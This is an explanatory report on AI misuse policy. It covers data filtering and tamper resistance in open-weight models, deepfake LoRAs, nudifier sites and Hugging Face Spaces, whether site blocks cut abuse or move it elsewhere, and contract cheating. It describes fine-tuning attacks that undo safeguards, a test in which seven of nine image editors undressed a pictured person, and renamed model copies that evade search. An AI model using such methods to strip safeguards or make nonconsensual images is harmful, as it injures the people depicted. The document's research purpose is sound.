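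Neither approach has made refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier work in which others could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. A step is one round of adjustments after the model has processed a batch of examples. For comparison, they trained some of their own models with both methods but left out TAR, a well-known alternative by Tamirisa and colleagues, because it was expensive and delicate to use. Two other teams had already found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

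### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents about it from the training data before training. They focused on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and measured the model's knowledge of it with a public multiple-choice test that contains no truly dangerous information.

The filter started with a keyword list. A language model drew up the terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of the documents that had failed and restored the ones it judged harmless. The strictest version discarded every document that failed, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

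The strictest version is therefore a keyword blocklist, and it works far better for filtering training data than in a chatbot. The people who wrote the documents weren't trying to get past it, so they had no reason to avoid the listed words. A false match also does little damage, because the model loses one harmless document out of hundreds of millions and no user gets a refusal.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on the biology test and about as well on everything else. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. Filtering added less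 than 1% to the computation required.

Some of this resistance may depend on the size of the attack. The attack used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion the models had originally trained on, and someone with more text and more money could train them further. The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one got only about half the biology questions right, on a test where guessing gets a quarter.

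Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pasted in or a search tool retrieved. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

### The dispute over filtering

Early follow-up experiments mostly supported filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They found that undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards, and that filtering reduced performance on the forbidden subject more in larger models. It would be good news if that trend continued at larger sizes, because larger models are usually more dangerous.

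Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. Normal training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts its text better. Between rounds of normal training on filtered data, they adjusted the weights in the opposite direction, to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical research as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. To bring a billion-weight model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

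In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged the main evidence for filtering. It took the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained and changed the unfiltered model's parameterisation, the way its numbers represent a calculation.

Two models can give identical answers but respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. For example, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 60 and then by 0.1. But if training adds 0.01 to the first number in each pair, the first product rises from 6 to 6.03, while the second rises only to 6.001.

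An easy change of this kind made the unfiltered model appear to resist tampering much like the filtered one, even though its training data still included the biology material. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers account for parameterisation.

This undermines the way researchers have measured resistance, although the filtered model still starts out knowing less biology. If a fully informed model can look resistant, the number of steps an attack needs may partly reflect the attacker's settings, and better settings might require far fewer. Glarou and Jaggi's result could have the same problem, since they also measured resistance by the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needed. For now, filtering seems worth doing because it is cheap and makes the released model less knowledgeable, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep the model that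 way.

The developers of Evo 2, a released model that works with genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of some viruses from its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that nobody knows how much the exclusion had achieved, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. The study therefore compares protein models of several sizes trained on differently filtered data, and measures how hard it is to restore what each one lacks.

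### Why fake nudes are a harder case

All of these experiments used text or biological sequences. Filtering is less likely to work for pictures. Someone who wants to restore missing knowledge about weapons has to find the right documents and judge whether they are accurate, but pornography is easy to find and anyone can judge whether the result looks right. Only one person has to restore the ability, because everyone else can download the resulting file.

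Ding and colleagues cite evidence that image models can generate child sexual abuse material even after developers have filtered their training data. A model that has separately learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to combine the two, so removing every illegal picture from the data wouldn't be enough.

Even if a developer removed all photos of real people from an image editor's training data, the editor could still alter a victim's photo, because the user supplies it with the request. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave a filtered language model the missing text.

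Removing nudity from the training data should still help somewhat, since a casual user may not know that an add-on file can restore what the model lacks. But many people do find such files. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open image models. Only 4% had names that advertised sexual content, but on Hugging Face these variants received about 10% of the monthly downloads.

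### Almost 35,000 models of real people

The add-on files that most directly concern victims are those that reproduce one person's face and body. Civitai had a "Celebrity" tag for them, and Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model with that tag. They did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons.

They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Four in five were LoRAs. The first appeared in November 2022, when the site opened. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and users uploaded almost 2,400 models in December 2024 alone. The researchers think Flux caused the rise because it produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt.

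Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted individual women and one depicted a man. In a separate sample of 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The tags don't show how many of these models people used to make sexual pictures. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags. The rule covered pictures on the site, not what a model could produce elsewhere, so a model with innocent sample pictures could stay. Download counts are also a poor measure of abuse, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

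A small group did much of the uploading. The 2,804 users who had shared at least one of these models averaged 12 each, and one user had shared 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active accounts could slow the supply. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all 34,439 models came to only about $1,500.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

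Civitai was more vulnerable to financial pressure than its users were. In May 2025, after payment companies objected to its content, it banned models of real people altogether. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that it had deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Pressure from payment companies got these models removed within a few weeks, which the site's own rule on sexual depictions had not done.

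Civitai had given the uploaders notice, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before they disappeared. The 5,000-plus copies that reached Hugging Face by July had names such as "Test model", so a search there for an actress's name would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website that matched each deleted model with its new address.

The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The count is a minimum, because 404 Media included only models it could trace to Hugging Face, and volunteers were still adding more. Even so, the ban seems to have done some good, since users then had to know about the archive to find these models, whereas before May anyone browsing Civitai could come across them by accident.

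Hugging Face could have found the copies more easily than a member of the public. The archive identified each model by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash even under different names, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes. Hugging Face could have checked every upload against such a list. This would also be a blocklist, and although renaming a file wouldn't evade it, changing the contents even slightly would, so it would work best against people who upload thousands of files in batches without altering them.

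Instead, Hugging Face seems to have relied on reports. Transformer's journalists sent the company a list of models for making deepfake porn, including one that reproduced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. According to their article, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of the models but not all, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report anything they found.

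### Free tools in a browser

Users don't always have to download an open-weight model to benefit from its lack of safeguards. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", free demonstrations that let people use a model through the browser. By July 2026, the site had 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models. Using a Space requires no technical skill. Because the model runs on a server, somebody could in principle check the requests.

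For their AI Forensics study, Bouchaud and Semenzin checked the code of nearly 500 Spaces for safeguards. The Spaces all produced pictures or video and were chosen from the most popular in 14 kinds of generative task. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none showed a check on the request. The review could have missed safeguards outside a Space's own code, such as those in the model itself.

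The researchers tested whether nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces had such safeguards. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and the same short, plain request to remove clothing. Seven complied. The researchers didn't disguise the request or try a second wording, so the test probably understates what a persistent user could get.

The third test used the researchers' own image-editing Spaces, whose logged requests were discussed earlier with filters. The Spaces returned an error message to every user instead of a picture, and the researchers kept no identifying information. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week.

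Bouchaud and Semenzin report that 73% of requests were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, or about 655 requests, three-fifths of the total. Women made up 95% of the people in those pictures. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all requests featured celebrities or other recognisable people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for Spaces of this kind, because theirs had no sexual branding. But the figure could also be too high, because each new wording of a request would count separately. A user who wants to undress a classmate in a photo may assume that a filter blocked the request and try five other wordings, while someone removing the background from a holiday photo may leave after one error message. People whom ChatGPT has already refused may also be more likely to look for a Space, so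 the figure is weak evidence about image editors in general.

The researchers don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated. They used another AI model to classify the requests and checked only some of its decisions by hand. These uncertainties affect the exact percentages, but they would have to be very large to change the finding that sexual requests outnumbered ordinary ones on an image editor that nobody had advertised for sexual use.

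### What Hugging Face could check

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the company their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. They don't accuse it of creating the tools, but they want it to moderate them. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

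Two days after the study appeared, US senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed Spaces before the public could use them and how many it had removed. Her letter, posted on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), says the company reportedly acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

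Hugging Face can find the tools that will undress someone without checking every request, by testing the tools themselves, much as the Tech Transparency Project tested phone apps. The company may be right that one filter can't cover everything, since each Space runs its own developer's code and a check that suits an image editor would be useless for a translation program.

Bouchaud and Semenzin built a prototype to do this automatically. On 5 August they reported that it had found Spaces capable of producing such images, which they took as evidence that the approach is technically feasible. The company would have to repeat the test, because a developer can change a Space after it passes. It could start with the most popular image editors, where a missing safeguard affects the most people, and require their developers to add an output check or lose the free hosting. Anyone could still download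 the same model and run it without the check, but they would need a suitable computer and some knowledge of how to set it up, whereas a Space requires only a browser and a photo.

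## Does blocking sites reduce abuse or move it?

If Hugging Face took down every image editor that will undress someone in a photo, some users would give up and others would look for another site. Displacement is the shift of users or suppliers to another tool or place after a block. To measure it, a researcher has to count use at the blocked site and at its substitutes, before and after the block. A researcher who counts use only at the blocked site will nearly always conclude that the block worked. The researcher also has to estimate what would have happened without the block, because use may have been rising or falling anyway.

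Published counts for nudifiers only partly show whether blocking sites reduces abuse or moves it. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly for pirated films, services that attack websites, and pornography.

### Piracy sites in Britain

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the three rounds, using records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing. The 2014 data cover 24,620 users' monthly visits to the blocked sites, other piracy sites, paid streaming services such as Netflix, and sites offering virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN gets around a local block by sending a user's traffic through a server elsewhere.

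Almost everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. Someone who had visited those sites 50 times a month lost much more than someone who had visited once, so if the heavy user's habits changed more, the blocks were probably the cause.

Blocking the Pirate Bay alone sent its users to other piracy sites and VPNs, with no lasting increase in paid streaming. After a round of blocks in 2013, paid streaming rose and visits to some kinds of piracy site fell, but VPN use rose too. Visits to the 53 sites blocked in 2014 fell by 88%, and the affected users also visited other piracy sites less and used paid streaming 7% to 12% more.

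Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. When one site is blocked, a user probably knows another, but when dozens are blocked, the user has to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. Subscribing to Netflix may then seem easier.

Even in 2012, displacement may have been far from complete. The heaviest users' monthly visits to the Pirate Bay fell from about 231 to about 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. But one visit elsewhere might replace several to the Pirate Bay, and the researchers may have missed copies of the site at new addresses. A Dutch study they cite found no lasting fall in total piracy after a similar block.

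The size of the 2014 effect is also uncertain. Heavy users' visits to other piracy sites were already falling slightly before the block, so Danaher and colleagues don't put a figure on the overall decline, which seems justified. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier analysis of the same blocks, estimated a 22% fall in total piracy among affected users. It also discloses that the Motion Picture Association of America gave unrestricted funding to the research programme behind it.

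These blocks left the films online, whereas the shutdown of Megaupload, which stored an enormous collection of pirated files, removed films and broke the links on many other piracy sites. Film companies' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5% afterwards, according to one study that Danaher and colleagues review. When authorities shut Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere, new link sites replaced it. A nudifier site that runs on an open-weight model is more like Kino.to, because the model remains available to other operators after the site closes.

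### Police seizures of attack services

vDOS, the traffic-flooding service that lost customers after PayPal cut it off, was one of many DDoS-for-hire services, also known as booters. Booters resemble nudifiers in several ways. They charge a few dollars a month, need almost no technical skill and attract teenagers, and some resell capacity to smaller sites through an API.

In December 2018, police seized 15 booter domains. One of the services already had a spare domain, which entered a list of the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Customers' old passwords still worked. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used five years of attack records to measure the effects of this and other police actions. Attacks fell for only a few weeks after the 2018 seizures, according to a summary of its results in *Assessing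 the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three of the services never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

The researchers also had four sets of attack records, some from decoy servers that attackers try to use and some from a security company's customers. These showed that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the seizures, then recovered within about six weeks. If the researchers had measured only visits, the seizures would have looked like a lasting success. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the police may not have caused all of the temporary fall. New booters seem to have taken much of the business, and the two largest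 booters had survived the seizures.

In May 2023, police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 booters returned, and the researchers found no clear effect on attacks. Nine of the 11 had already returned after the first seizure, so the operators who were easiest to discourage had presumably quit by then.

Police had redirected the seized domains to a warning page, which let the researchers see what visitors did next. Visitors from about a quarter of the IP addresses that reached the page tried more than one seized booter. Many customers evidently knew of several services, which is what Danaher and colleagues' explanation would predict in a market where displacement is easy.

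Warning adverts were a much cheaper intervention and did surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the warnings that state attorneys general asked search engines to show people looking for nudifiers.

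### Adult sites after age-check laws

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Two of its biggest competitors ignored the laws, so their visitors noticed no change.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to measure how people responded to age-verification laws. It compared each state studied with a combination of states without such laws whose searches had followed the same pattern before the law. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower than expected. Searches for a major site that ignored the law were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

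Subtracting these percentages from each other would be misleading, because each is relative to a different number of searches. Google also infers location from internet addresses, so when people in Florida connect through another state, it no longer counts their searches as coming from Florida.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems. They had browsing records from about 550,000 American adults' devices, and the location assigned to each device did not change when its owner used a VPN. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the drop in searches that Lang and colleagues found. But time on the 25 largest adult sites together fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on those sites:

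- About 50 were on sites that never complied.
- About 30 continued on the compliant sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs.
- About 10 moved from compliant to non-compliant sites.
- About 10 stopped.

Counting only the compliant sites, about one hour of browsing in five stopped. The records exclude private browsing and all devices owned by minors, the people the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but households with children cut back more than those without, so it is hard to guess how teenagers responded.

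### When blocking worked

| Case | Change at the blocked sites | Change elsewhere | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Bay, 2012 | Visits fell by 80% to 95% | Users visited other torrent sites and VPN sites more | No lasting increase in paid streaming |
| 53 piracy sites, 2014 | Visits fell by 88% | Users visited other piracy sites less | Paid streaming rose by 7% to 12% among affected users |
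| 48 booters, 2022 | About half returned, with 80% to 90% fewer visits | New booters appeared | Attacks fell by 20% to 40% for about six weeks |
| Adult sites, from 2023 | Time on Pornhub fell by 54% | Users turned to VPNs and non-compliant sites | Time on the largest adult sites fell by about 10% |

The 2014 piracy blocks, which covered many sites at once, had the best results. Users also still had an easy legal way to watch the same films. Booter customers had no legal way to knock an opponent offline, and most users of adult sites could keep watching for free with a VPN or on another site.

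Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no legal substitute either. This could make a block more effective, since people who won't break the law would have to stop. But anyone who still wants the picture has reason to keep looking and many other sites to try. Blocking ten of the 181 nudifiers that ISD found would leave 171 unblocked, so it would be closer to the Pirate Bay block than to the 2014 round.

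A temporary or partial reduction is still worthwhile. A 20% fall in the number of fake nudes for six weeks would spare many people. Vu and colleagues also argue that it would be a significant success if only skilled individuals could launch booter attacks, rather than any teenager who can buy one. The same is true of nudifiers, as long as general assistants refuse to make fake nudes.

### Counting visits to nudifiers

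The traffic counts for nudifiers are much rougher than the studies of piracy or booters.

| Source | Period | Sites | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 nudifiers | More than 24 million unique visitors |
| Indicator | October 2025 | Ten of the top sites it tracked | More than 10 million visits |
| ISD | Winter 2025–26 | 181 websites | More than 40 million unique visitors a month |
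| Mantzarlis and Shultz | October 2026 | The ten most visited sites | More than 38 million visits |

The last count comes from *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an Indicator article by Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026). Indicator's two figures don't establish that traffic almost quadrupled in a year, because they may cover largely different sites. Indicator described the first group as ten of the top sites it tracked and the second as the ten most visited. A new list of the most popular sites is also more likely to include sites that have grown than sites that have shrunk. ISD's largest site alone had 9 million visitors a month, nearly as many as the visits to all ten sites in Indicator's 2025 group. Either that group left out at least one very large site or traffic rose very quickly within a few months.

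The other rows are also hard to compare. One visitor can make several visits, and a person who uses three sites may count as three unique visitors in a total across sites.

Similarweb, the analytics company that supplied the 2026 figures, estimates traffic from samples. Vu and colleagues checked its estimates for booters against visits to their own warning page. The estimates were too low, but they rose and fell with the actual visits (the correlation was 0.81, where 1 is perfect). This makes such estimates more useful for tracking the same sites over time than for measuring the size of the trade.

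Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, when San Francisco also announced its first ten closures. This is the best comparison over time, but if Indicator chose only sites that were still running in October, the total would miss any traffic lost when other sites closed. It might even rise because users of the closed sites had moved to the ones still open.

Clothoff's main domain had 1.98 million visits that October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator. That is a gain of roughly a million visits, while the ten sites together gained only about 400,000. If Clothoff was one of the ten, the other nine lost about 600,000 between them, though this estimate is rough because the two comparisons use slightly different starting points. Such a loss would fit displacement from weaker nudifiers to a stronger one, but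 Clothoff may simply have advertised more.

These figures also measure visits, which the booter seizures showed can be misleading. Researchers could check traffic to booter sites against counts of actual attacks, but nobody outside the nudifier sites knows how many pictures those sites make.

### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes was a site for sharing deepfakes, so its closure didn't remove anyone's access to nudifiers. Indicator counted the closure as progress against the spread of the images, but found that they were as easy to make as ever.

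There is some evidence that the sharing of deepfake pornography moved elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, examines how this material responded to new laws and to action by platforms. Medeiros and colleagues cite it as evidence that the TAKE IT DOWN Act shifted users to other platforms, and that removing material from one platform moves it to another.

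In *It Takes a Forum*, a study of 4chan and Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues looked for displacement after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and users complained that they now had to make private replacements. The researchers call this possible displacement. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they could not compare mentions before and after it, and the rise could have had another cause.

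Reddit users sometimes described moving between nudifiers. When one on the messaging service Telegram stopped working, one person asked whether there was a backup, another complained about losing unused credits, and a third posted a link to an alternative. Alternatives were easy to find, since 27% of the people who promoted nudifiers on these forums had linked to more than one. Referral rewards gave them a reason to keep posting links. After one heavily promoted app changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel users' credits, mentions of it dropped sharply.

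A person who loses access to a nudifier can't rely on strangers on the forums to make images for free. Medeiros and colleagues identified 17,702 requests on 4chan for someone to make an image, and only 62 received one or a resource for making it. Their software missed some replies, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion. The person might instead learn to make the images himself, which takes time, or find another commercial site.

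Some activity also moved to places the researchers could not monitor. Experienced 4chan users directed others to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, and some cited American law as the reason. On 21 November 2025, the whole 4chan community moved to another board, so counting posts only on the old board would have made the abuse appear to have stopped. The new board's archives forbid automated collection, and the study had to stop.

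### Did nudification migrate to general tools?

Dedicated nudification sites were still heavily used after ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gained the ability to make revealing pictures. The ten most popular sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, ten months after the Grok scandal. People sometimes describe the history of nudification as a migration from dedicated sites to general-purpose models. If users were leaving the sites, traffic should have fallen. There is no reliable trend to test this, but the sites had far too many visits in October to have been abandoned.

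"Spread" describes what happened to the abuse better than "moved". Grok probably made many of its sexualised images for people who would never have looked for a nudifier. Meanwhile, the dedicated sites kept selling full nudity and sexual scenes, which most assistants refuse to make. Some users may have switched from one to the other, and some may use both, but the traffic counts can't show this because they don't track individuals.

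General models were already popular among skilled users before the scandal. Between June and November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.9% of the AI model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues found on 4chan, and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%.

The two kinds of tool also overlap. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that at least two of the nudifiers they examined sent users' photos to a model the sites labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label could be wrong, but if it is right, these sites have their own names and customers but use a general-purpose model to produce the images.

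Booters also depended on shared suppliers. Ten booters accounted for 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded from resellers and other customers, so seizing a large booter could also disrupt smaller services that relied on it. Police can't cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because every operator can keep a copy.

### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning of 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still accessible in Germany and Italy. They also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent.

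This is a poor start, but it doesn't show that blocking failed. The ban does not automatically make internet providers block the sites, and regulators had had only a few hours to act. Making a nude of the person in the test picture was also not itself a violation, because she didn't exist. The test shows that the sites did not refuse nudity in general. Some may still have a way to check consent for real people, though this is less likely.

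The audit is more useful as a baseline for measuring later changes in traffic. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about one in six of their visits worldwide. If EU traffic falls over the coming months while traffic elsewhere stays level, the ban or its enforcement is probably having an effect. If both fall, something else may be responsible.

Researchers would need to include new sites and copies of old ones, or they would mistake a move to a new address for a decline. VPNs would also cause errors, because a user in Berlin who connects through a server in New York may appear to be in the United States. A panel like the one Brown and colleagues used would avoid this error. To find out whether users had switched to general assistants, researchers would also need figures from the companies that run them.

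### The cost of a domain block

A domain block stops every use of a site, abusive or not. Let p be the abusive share of all uses. Out of 100 uses, the block stops 100p abusive ones and 100(1 − p) others, so the number of benign uses lost for each abusive use stopped is

(1 − p) / p.

The last column of the table below accounts for displacement. It assumes that only one in five abusive uses stops and the rest move elsewhere, which is roughly what Brown and colleagues found for time spent on compliant adult sites. It also assumes that every benign use is lost.

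| Target | Abusive share, p | Benign uses lost per abusive use stopped | The same, if four in five abusive uses move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudifier (assumed) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Open image editors on Hugging Face | 0.61 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| Grok's account on X, late December 2025 | At least 0.125 | At most 7 | At most 35 |
| General assistant (assumed) | 0.001 | 999 | 4,995 |

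The share for open image editors comes from the 655 abusive and 426 non-abusive requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged. Repeated attempts by the same people may have inflated the share. The Grok figure counts every picture of someone in minimal clothing as abusive, although some people had asked for pictures of themselves.

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because innocent users can switch to other tools too. A person who wants to brighten a holiday photo has dozens of other editors available. If innocent and abusive users find substitutes at the same rate, the ratio is the same as in the third column.

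The formula also treats all uses as equally important, which almost nobody would accept. Someone who thinks preventing one fake nude is worth losing 100 ordinary uses should support a block whenever the abusive share of requests is above 1/101, or about 1%. By this standard, Indonesia and Malaysia had a reasonable case for blocking Grok in January, even if four in five of the abusive requests moved elsewhere. The same standard would not justify blocking an assistant with one abusive request in a thousand. Someone who thinks preventing one fake nude is worth losing 1,000 ordinary uses could support that block too, provided the abuse actually stopped.

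The 61% applies only to a few image editors. The abusive share across all of Hugging Face is much smaller, because most of what the site hosts has nothing to do with photos of people. An internet provider that blocked the whole domain would block all of that too, while Hugging Face can remove one editor and leave everything else online.

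## Does the same happen to other capabilities?

Australia has used a domain blocklist against another service that ChatGPT can partly replace, the sale of assessed work to university students. In September 2020, Australia made it illegal to sell or advertise this service. The regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has had internet providers block the sellers' websites since August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Photo-location tools and chatbots sold to criminals also overlap with general-purpose models, but there is much less evidence about the effects of restricting them.

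### Essay sites in Australia

Contract cheating means paying someone else to do an assignment. According to TEQSA, people in Australia had visited the first 40 sites on the blocklist about 450,000 times a month. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* reports that the list has since grown to 475 sites. The agency has also worked with social media companies to remove the sellers' adverts. TEQSA's *Cheating websites blocked* put the number of disrupted accounts at 841 when the list had almost 290 sites.

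These sites are about as suitable for blocking as dedicated nudifiers. They sell work that students must do themselves, so blocking the sites takes little of value from anyone else.

In April 2024, TEQSA reported a "substantial reduction in internet traffic" to cheating sites. It gave no figures, and traffic to a blocked site nearly always falls. The agency thought its actions and ChatGPT might both be changing how the sellers behaved. The two arrived within about three months of each other, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

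Some sellers carried on, and by 2024 they were emailing students directly and joining class group chats. TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026) warned in February that they were also recruiting on campuses, which a domain blocklist can't prevent. Powers (2026), in *On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat*, describes a first-year student who met people in bright pink hats on his way to a lecture. He scanned their code and joined a group of more than 400 people on the messaging app WeChat. Some accounts that had posed as classmates then tried to sell him "tutoring".

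### Chegg and the law on cheating services

Chegg, a large, publicly listed American company, was the first company to pay a penalty under the 2020 law. It let subscribers submit study questions, which human experts in India answered. Chegg admitted that the experts had completed assessed work for Monash University students on three occasions in 2021 and 2022, and in March 2026 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$500,000.

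Chegg trained its experts to act as a sort of keyword filter by looking for signs of assessed work, such as the words "exam", "test" or "quiz". They still answered questions from an electronic exam and from a programming assignment with the marks printed beside each task.

*Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (Lenehan, 2026) also records that Chegg's Australian subscribers fell by 72%, from about 117,216 in 2022 to 33,140. Its worldwide subscribers fell by 65% between 2022 and 2025, from about 8.1 million to 2.87 million, which an Australian blocklist can't explain. General assistants are a likely cause, because they answer the same questions at little or no cost, but the judgment gives no reason for the decline.

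If Chegg broke the law by answering an assignment, ChatGPT might break it too. In early 2023, Colbran, Beer and Cowling, three academics at CQUniversity in Australia, argued that ChatGPT fell within the law's broad definition of a cheating service when it did a substantial part of a student's assessed work. They thought liability might depend on whether the provider charged for the service. TEQSA, the regulator, can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, but they expected that trying to block ChatGPT would put TEQSA at odds with the wider community because ChatGPT has many legitimate uses.

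The Chegg judgment may have made such a case harder. The law forbids providing "work" to students, and the judge took this to mean a person's intellectual labour rather than the finished answer. The judge wanted to keep the law broad, so that companies couldn't escape it by arguing about what they had produced. But read literally, that definition may exclude an essay that no person laboured over. Chegg concerned only human experts, so another court could decide differently about AI.

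### What students do with assistants

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of undergraduates in Britain had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The survey covered 1,054 full-time students in December 2025. The most common use was to explain a concept (61%). A quarter had put AI-generated text into their work after editing it, and 12% had included it without editing, up from 3% in 2024.

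Some universities allow or require students to use AI, so not all of that 12% were cheating. Even if they all were, blocking generative AI for everyone in the survey would have taken a study aid from about seven students who had never pasted in AI text for every student who had.

Australian figures are similarly hard to interpret. The plagiarism-detection company Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). The software estimates the likelihood that AI helped write the text, which doesn't show whether the student broke a rule.

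*Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?* (Curtis, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of more than 2,100 students at six Australian universities, in which 14% said they had copied AI text without acknowledging it. Only 2% had plagiarised in this way alone. Most of the others who had copied AI text had also plagiarised in older ways, such as copying from another student. At the one university Curtis had followed since 2004, the share of students who had ever plagiarised fell from more than 80% to 57%.

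This looks more like existing cheats taking up a convenient new method than a large new group of students starting to cheat. But students may not admit to cheating even in an anonymous survey, and AI assistants have improved a great deal since 2024.

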